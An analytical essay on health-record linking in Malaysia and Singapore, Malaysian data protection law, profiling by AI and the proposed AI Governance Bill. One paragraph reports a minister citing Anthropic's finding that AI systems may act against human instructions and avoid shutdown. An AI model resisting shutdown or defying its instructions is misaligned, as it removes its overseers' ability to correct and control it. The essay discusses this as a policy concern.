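The medical case for linking records is strong. Doctors in an emergency can see a patient's allergies and current medicines, and patients who change hospitals avoid paying for the same test twice. Khazanah Research Institute's *Moving on to Digitalising Patient Health Records* (2023) suggests that the ministry could also use the records to find people due for cancer screening. It also proposes linking the records to a national social protection registry in future, to direct welfare services better. That would mean using medical data for purposes well outside medicine, so it would need a clear legal basis.

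The drawback is that a breach of a linked system can expose a patient's whole history rather than just one clinic's records. Tan and Mukhriz describe how criminals blackmail hospitals twice, first by locking staff out of their systems and then by threatening to publish the data. In Finland, attackers broke into a psychotherapy centre's files and also blackmailed individual patients, threatening to release transcripts of their sessions. Tan and Mukhriz also mention that insurers could charge people with medical conditions more.

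In November 2026, Malaysia's Health Ministry detected unauthorised access to a file storage and sharing platform at one of its facilities. The ministry said its main systems were working normally and the intruders had not encrypted its main databases. It blocked public access to the platform, reset passwords and worked with the national cybersecurity agency, according to Astro Awani's *Sistem utama, perkhidmatan kesihatan KKM tidak terjejas akibat insiden keselamatan siber*. It also warned the public that downloading or spreading illegally obtained government documents was an offence. The ministry did not say whether the platform held patient data. If the platform did, the PDPA did not require the ministry to tell the patients, though it might have required a private hospital to do so.

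Gong proposes to address the tension by linking the records and regulating their use, so that patients trust the system enough to join it. This seems right but incomplete. Her 2024 article does not mention the government exemption, although most hospital care is public and she had raised the exemption two years earlier. Her test for acceptable use, better health for as many people as possible, is easier to apply to a drug company than to a ministry, because officials could claim that almost any project meets it, including the welfare link. She does not say who would enforce the rules or what patients could do if the rules were broken.

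### Singapore's compulsory record

Singapore has dealt with several of these questions in one statute. Its National Electronic Health Record dates from 2011, but private providers could choose whether to take part. By October 2023 only about one in seven private institutions contributed any data, according to *How you gain if doctors can call up all your health records*, a newspaper commentary by Teo, the dean of a public health school in Singapore. Parliament passed the Health Information Bill on 12 January 2026, and the government intends it to take effect from early 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Health Information Bill passed in parliament* (2026).

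Every licensed provider, public or private, will be legally required to contribute key information. *What is the Health Information Bill?* (gov.sg, 2026) lists allergies, vaccinations, diagnoses, medications, laboratory results, radiological images and discharge summaries. This is close to the minimum data set that Gong wants.

Patients cannot keep their information out of the system, but they can limit who sees it. By default, a patient's healthcare providers have access. Through an app, the patient can check which providers have viewed the record, report unauthorised access, or restrict viewing to chosen providers. Allergies and vaccinations stay visible even if the patient restricts access, as Singapore's Ministry of Health explains in *Health Information Bill to Support Coordinated Care Across Singapore's Healthcare Ecosystem*. The law also bans access for employment or insurance purposes,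 except for listed medical examinations that other laws require or permit. Doctors must clear an extra safeguard before they can read sexual or psychiatric information.

Teo thinks patients should generally leave access open, because a complete record makes treatment safer. He concedes that the change may threaten the survival of some small clinics that still use paper. The government is offering them training and a list of approved systems.

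Most private clinics in Singapore, a rich and well-connected city, did not join during the twelve years they had to do so voluntarily. This suggests that Gong's first measure, literacy campaigns and better equipment, is unlikely to be enough in Malaysia. Enforced standards would not solve the problem either, since a clinic can keep its records in the correct format without sharing them.

Compulsion does make the security problem larger. Six of the ten data breaches reported in Singapore over two months in late 2026 involved healthcare-related organisations, according to CNA's *Singapore's healthcare cyber breaches expose growing risks beyond hospitals, warn experts* (2026). One may have exposed the personal data of up to 4,064 healthcare staff. Lai reported in *Data breaches* (2026) that the health ministry found no unauthorised access to patients' health records. The breaches are therefore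 a warning about the sector, but they don't show that the national record has failed.

### Malaysia's rollout by late 2026

In May 2023 Malaysia's health minister expected a nationwide rollout by 2026. The ministry's current schedule, which it gave Parliament in February 2026, ends in 2029.

| Facilities | Digitalised by the time of the reply | Planned for 2026 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health clinics | 412 | 137 | 588 by the end of 2027 |
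| Dental clinics | 120 | no separate figure | 458 by the end of 2027 |
| Hospitals | 23 | 16 | 113 by the end of 2029 |

The figure for clinics has risen well above the 9% of 2020. The hospital figure is lower than the earlier 25%, but it covers only hospitals with the Total Hospital Information System, and the earlier figure probably included simpler systems.

Funding has also grown, with the 2027 budget putting RM1 billion into electronic medical records, partly to extend them to more than 2,000 clinics. In October the minister, Dzulkefly Ahmad, said the ministry would soon open a national tender in four zones so that no single supplier took everything, according to Astro Awani's *Tender EMR nasional bakal dibuka dalam masa terdekat, dibahagi kepada empat zon*. Using several suppliers could easily recreate the incompatible systems of the past, but Dzulkefly said all of them would have to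 follow HL7, an international standard for exchanging health data. If the contracts hold suppliers to that standard, this is the enforcement Gong asked for, at least within the public sector.

Private care is further behind. The ministry has been asking private providers to adopt a common format, the Malaysia Patient Summary, but CodeBlue's *MOH To Integrate 90,000 Medical Imaging Records Into MySejahtera* (2026) pointed out that the ministry did not say how far the public and private sectors were connected. In June the ministry was testing a MySejahtera function that would let patients choose which records to share with public and private doctors, according to The Star's *MySejahtera app to allow patients to share cross-clinic health info* (2026). At that point the function worked only between government facilities. Even within government, the ministry was still standardising systems in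 late November so that its clinics and hospitals could eventually share patient information, according to The Star's *Patient data digitalisation in govt clinics, hospitals ongoing, says Hanifah* (2026).

This function relies on consent, which fits Gong's and Mukhriz's emphasis on patient control better than Singapore's default does. But a patient who arrives unconscious cannot approve anything, and one who never opens the app may share nothing, so Malaysia would need an emergency rule like Singapore's for allergies.

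The law has changed least. In January 2025 the head of the ministry's digital health department said that its main statutes, which date from 1971, 1988 and 1997, were old and that digital healthcare needed new ones, according to Scoop's *MoH mulls new laws for digitisation of healthcare sector* (2025). A parliamentary committee on health recommended reviewing the laws that protect patient data and said that sharing should require the individual's consent, according to CodeBlue's *MOH Mulls Digital Medical Certificates, E-Prescriptions* (2025). No health data bill appears to have reached Parliament by late November 2026. Until one does, a patient's control over a public record will depend largely on the app's design, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament.

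## What data rules can and cannot do about AI

AI models are trained on data, so rules about who may collect and share records also affect what developers can build. Companies can use the models to infer things that people never disclosed. For example, an insurer could guess a patient's diagnosis from other data even if the patient kept it out of every shared record. Gong has written about inference since 2019 and about regulating AI since at least 2023.

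### Profiling and three levels of harm

In 2019, Gong and Chiam argued that limiting who sees a record was no longer enough to protect privacy. An analyst can profile people from their searches, their online interactions and the places where they go online, even if none of these seems sensitive, and may also infer something new, such as a raised risk of illness. Gong and Chiam described harm at three levels.

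Ride-hailing data can harm individuals because a passenger's regular trips reveal a home address, a workplace and private habits. In 2016 a whistle-blower alleged in a lawsuit that Uber employees had used location data to track politicians, celebrities and former partners. Gong and Chiam noted that Grab, the main local equivalent, collects similar data under its privacy policy. Grab could therefore track people in the same way, though this isn't evidence that it has.

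Their next level is harm to vulnerable groups. Researchers have used the language of Facebook posts to estimate who is susceptible to depression. According to Gong and Chiam, health insurers use such predictions to find hidden health problems, and may charge more to customers who are not at risk. Better algorithms would reduce that error, but accurate predictions could also make insurance unaffordable for people who are ill.

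Their example of harm to society was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Several hundred thousand Facebook users took a personality quiz and agreed to share their data with the app behind it. The app also collected their friends' data without the friends' knowledge, which brought the total to more than 87 million users. Cambridge Analytica bought the data, built psychological profiles of voters and targeted advertisements at them in the 2016 US presidential election.

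Gong and Chiam wrote only that this "potentially" gave Donald Trump's campaign an unfair advantage. They were less careful about Britain's referendum on EU membership in the same year, claiming that exploited Facebook data and misleading advertisements "led to" the Leave result. Their example is the journalist Carole Cadwalladr's account of Ebbw Vale, a traditionally left-wing town where Facebook users saw false information about Turkish immigration. One town is weak evidence for a claim about a national vote. Showing that the advertisements decided the result would require an estimate of how many votes they changed.

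### Why companies keep collecting

Gong returned to data collection in February 2025 in *What AI Risks Concern Malaysia?*, written with her KRI colleague Khoo Wei Yang. Gong and Khoo (2025) explain that platforms compete by offering accurate analytics, so each gains by collecting as much data as it can. They say that "none of this is technically illegal". The PDPA does ban excessive collection, but the ban is weak enough that they are mostly right in practice.

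They also argue that data rules achieve little where the public knows and cares little about privacy, and where a few platforms set the terms for sharing and using data. This is a good argument against relying on consent, but a weaker one against limits on collection, which bind a company whether or not its users care. Public awareness would still help with enforcement, because people who don't know their rights are unlikely to complain to the regulator.

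Gong's 2023 article with Jun-E Tan is mainly about the power of large firms. They describe how the reporter Kashmir Hill tried to live without Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and found ordinary routines extremely difficult. A user who cannot realistically leave a platform has little power to refuse its terms. Regional companies such as Grab and GoTo are only a partial alternative, because many take money from the investment arms of large American and Chinese technology firms.

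Gong and Tan doubted that the industry would regulate itself, and pointed out that Microsoft and Twitter had dismantled ethics teams during layoffs. They wanted binding global rules on AI, with a fund to help underrepresented communities take part in writing them. This would suit a country like Malaysia, which mostly buys digital technology and has little say over it. But the states and firms that would have to accept the rules benefit from the current arrangement, and Gong and Tan conceded that enforcement was unresolved.

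Companies also collect data on their workers. Gong and Suhaimi (2026), in *AI and the Future of Work*, observe that the software assigning jobs to gig workers continually records their performance. Workers rarely see these data, though platforms may. Gong and Suhaimi recommend a clear process for complaints and appeals, but not a right for workers to see the data. Without the data, a driver would find it hard to argue an appeal. The PDPA may already give workers this right of access. Its definition of personal data includes opinions about a person, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Malaysia*, so a driver's rating probably counts, and the driver could ask for it under the access principle.

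### AI risks beyond data

Gong and Khoo sort AI risks into three types: being left behind by slow adoption, unintended harm, and malicious use. Poor data causes some of the unintended harm. Image generators, for instance, tend to draw doctors as men because they were trained on more pictures of male doctors. But better data rules would not have stopped the American lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented, and such rules would do little to stop criminals from using AI for fraud.

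Gong and Khoo therefore propose four ways to prepare: clear guidelines and governance frameworks, better skills, public education, and more money, staff and infrastructure. They end by advising Malaysia to act now "without speculating about uncertain risks such as AI superintelligence". According to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, Gobind told Parliament in October 2026 that the government recognised the risk of AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, as the American developer Anthropic had reported. He was talking about autonomous AI, not superintelligence, but loss of control had become one of the government's stated reasons for an AI law.

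The three types of risk come from the KRI report that Tan and colleagues published in January 2025. KRI interviewed more than 20 people involved in AI and held a roundtable on 27 August 2024 with officials, companies, academics, civil society groups and independent experts, according to Bernama's *KRI Suggests Govt Establish Central National AI Agency* (2024). Khazanah Research Institute's *Navigating Malaysia's AI future* reports that participants disagreed about how to balance innovation with safety, but that there was some consensus that Malaysian institutions and the public were not ready. Their views are reasonable evidence of where informed people see problems, but not of how often AI causes harm in Malaysia.

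One of the report's six recommendations is to strengthen data governance. The Edge Malaysia's *Clarity on AI's impact crucial for governance framework* (2025) summarises this as reinforcing existing frameworks for AI-related risks, and agreeing on trustworthy common principles for data sharing so that developers can build better technology for local conditions. According to the report, national structures still hinder the exchange of information between the public and private sectors, despite a National Data Sharing Policy.

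Another recommendation is independent oversight of AI, including data on the harm it causes and on high-risk uses by the government and large corporations. This would help fill the gap in the report's own evidence and give outsiders some view of how the state uses AI, which the PDPA does not provide.

### What consent does not cover

Khoo had explained a deeper problem in the October 2024 Khazanah Research Institute article on data relationality. Privacy laws based on consent assume that people control what others know about them by choosing what to disclose. In Khoo's example, Alice shares only her browsing history with a financial platform. Other users have also disclosed their social class and the financial products they prefer. The platform trains a model on their data to learn which browsing habits go with which class, then applies the pattern to Alice. It can then target her with advertisements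 based on her likely social class, which she never disclosed.

The PDPA covers more of this than Khoo's argument suggests. Once the platform attaches its guess about Alice's class to her account, the guess is probably personal data, and she could ask to see and correct it. But the pattern describes a type of customer and identifies nobody, so it probably falls outside the Act. Alice cannot remove it by withdrawing her consent, because it came from other people's data. The platform might also use such patterns to decide which neighbourhoods never see its cheapest loans, which would disadvantage residents without identifying any of them.

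*Addressing Data-centred Rights* (Tan, 2023) had made a related argument using the idea of a "digital double", the set of data points that represents a person when an organisation makes a decision. Tan wanted protection to cover non-personal data and metadata if someone could draw inferences from them, and wanted the government to regulate the applications that use the data.

Gong's proposed limits on collecting and keeping behavioural surplus partly address both colleagues' points. If the platform is not allowed to record Alice's browsing, it has much less data to put into its model. The limits protect her even if she doesn't understand how the model works, and they leave the platform with less data from other customers to train on. A deadline for deletion helps less, because deleting old records does not remove what a model has already learned from them. The platform can also still draw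 conclusions from any data it may lawfully keep. Purpose limitation would restrict that if the law required narrow purposes.

### The guidelines of April 2026

On 30 April 2026 the Personal Data Protection Commissioner issued three guidelines that deal with some of these uses. They cover automated decisions and profiling, impact assessments, and data protection by design, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDP Commissioner launches Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). Rajah & Tann Asia's *Launch of Personal Data Protection Guideline for Automated Decision-Making and Profiling* points out that the PDPA itself has no specific provisions on automated decisions.

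The first guideline applies when an automated process affects someone's legal rights or has another significant effect on them, such as determining whether they get credit, a job, a university place or a better price. The company should tell people that it uses such a process, what kinds of decisions it makes this way, why, and what the consequences could be. If someone withdraws consent in writing, the company must stop. In Alice's case, an automated refusal of a loan would meet the threshold, but an advertisement for a loan probably would not.

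The commissioner said the guidelines would "retain human elements" where companies use AI to make decisions, according to The Star's *JPDP rolls out new guidelines to strengthen data protection, including AI use* (2026). The 2025 consultation had proposed a right to refuse fully automated decisions with significant effects and a right to ask for human review, as Rahmat Lim & Partners (2025) reported. Both law firms describe human review in the final guideline as a best practice for companies that use AI, which suggests the regulator softened the proposal.

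Rahmat Lim & Partners also note that the guideline's definition of profiling can include generalising about populations from one person's data. The definition reflects the issue Khoo raised, but the threshold still depends on the effect on an individual.

A company needs to do an impact assessment if it expects to handle data on enough people that it would have to appoint a data protection officer. Smaller projects may also need one if the risk is high, as when a company collects location data to track spending patterns. The company describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary, identifies the risks, chooses safeguards and rates the risk that remains. In 2023, Gong and Tan asked for AI impact assessments that would also examine effects on society.

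The design guideline advises companies to build systems that collect, use and keep as little personal data as possible. This advice comes closest to Gong's own limits, but companies don't have to follow it.

All three guidelines are based on the PDPA, so the government exemption weakens them too. One of their examples of a decision with legal effect is the refusal of a social benefit provided by law. In most cases, a government agency would make that decision.

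### The AI Governance Bill

Malaysia's AI Governance Bill would regulate AI systems directly, as Tan had recommended. The National AI Office published a consultation paper on 10 July 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) explain that the bill would cover both developers and deployers (the people or organisations that put a system to use). They would have to give "due regard" to five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and responsible data governance. Responsible data governance requires data to be fit for purpose, properly sourced and protected against misuse.

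The paper sorts systems into three tiers. The bill would ban systems developed or deployed with intent to cause harm. Systems that risk causing harm without that intent would need risk assessments, documentation, human oversight and monitoring, according to Baker McKenzie. Low-risk systems would face lighter requirements.

Much therefore depends on what counts as harm. The paper lists death, bodily injury, unlawful deprivation of a fundamental liberty under the constitution, and breach of any written law. An insurer that raises premiums because of a prediction from Facebook posts causes no death or injury, so this would probably count as harm only if it broke another law. The bill would then have the same gaps as the PDPA. But the list is only a baseline, and the drafters could add unfair profiling to it.

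The bill might also reach some government systems. The proposed exemptions cover personal use and systems used solely for national defence or security, and neither law firm mentions a general exemption for the state. Tan's 2023 article reports that Penang's state government was using facial recognition with street cameras, and that courts in Sabah and Sarawak were piloting statistical analysis to help with sentencing for drug and rape offences. The government would find it hard to justify exempting the sentencing system on national security grounds, but it might try to do so for the cameras.

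Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including near misses, and the public could complain. This would provide some of the information on harm that the KRI report called for. In September Gobind expected to table the bill by the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). In late November he told Parliament that the government was also setting up a Malaysia AI Safety Institute to research and test AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026).

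### Public data as material for AI

The government also wants to supply data for AI. On 10 February 2026 it launched a policy on digitising public-sector data and expanded MyGDX, the platform agencies use to exchange records. Gobind linked both to the plan to make Malaysia an "AI nation" by 2030, saying that government data must be digital to be used in developing new technologies, as Bernama (2026) reported. The policy also sets common standards to prepare for AI agents across government agencies, according to MLex's *Malaysia links public-sector data overhaul to AI Nation 2030 push* (2026).

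By then 81 agencies had joined MyGDX, and its systems had processed over 23 million transactions. The shared data include students' records, passport checks, disability status and driving licences, according to Bernama. The PDPA would not require an agency to ask people before training a model on records it already holds.

Gong's preference for open public data conflicts with her demand for strict privacy when AI models need data about individuals. A ministry can publish rainfall records or the number of pupils in each district, and anyone can train a model on them without learning about a particular person. But a model that predicts which pupils will drop out, or which patients need screening, usually has to be trained on individual records. Strict purpose limitation would rule out many such projects, and removing names from the records would not fully solve the problem.

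Weak privacy rules would not necessarily help local developers, because the large platforms could also use open data and combine it with the surplus behavioural data they already hold. But if agencies share nothing, Malaysian developers may have to rely on foreign models trained on little data about the country. A reasonable compromise would be to publish statistics openly and let approved researchers train models on individual records inside a secure government system. The agency would keep the records and, before releasing a model, check that nobody could use it to recover personal details.

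The 2027 budget includes plans for a "sovereign AI cloud" to protect strategic national information, according to Astro Awani. This partly answers Gong's 2022 question about whether citizens' data should leave the country. Gobind said controls should be proportionate to the risk and Malaysia would stay open to cross-border trade. A domestic cloud would settle where the data is stored, but agencies would still need rules on who may train models on it.
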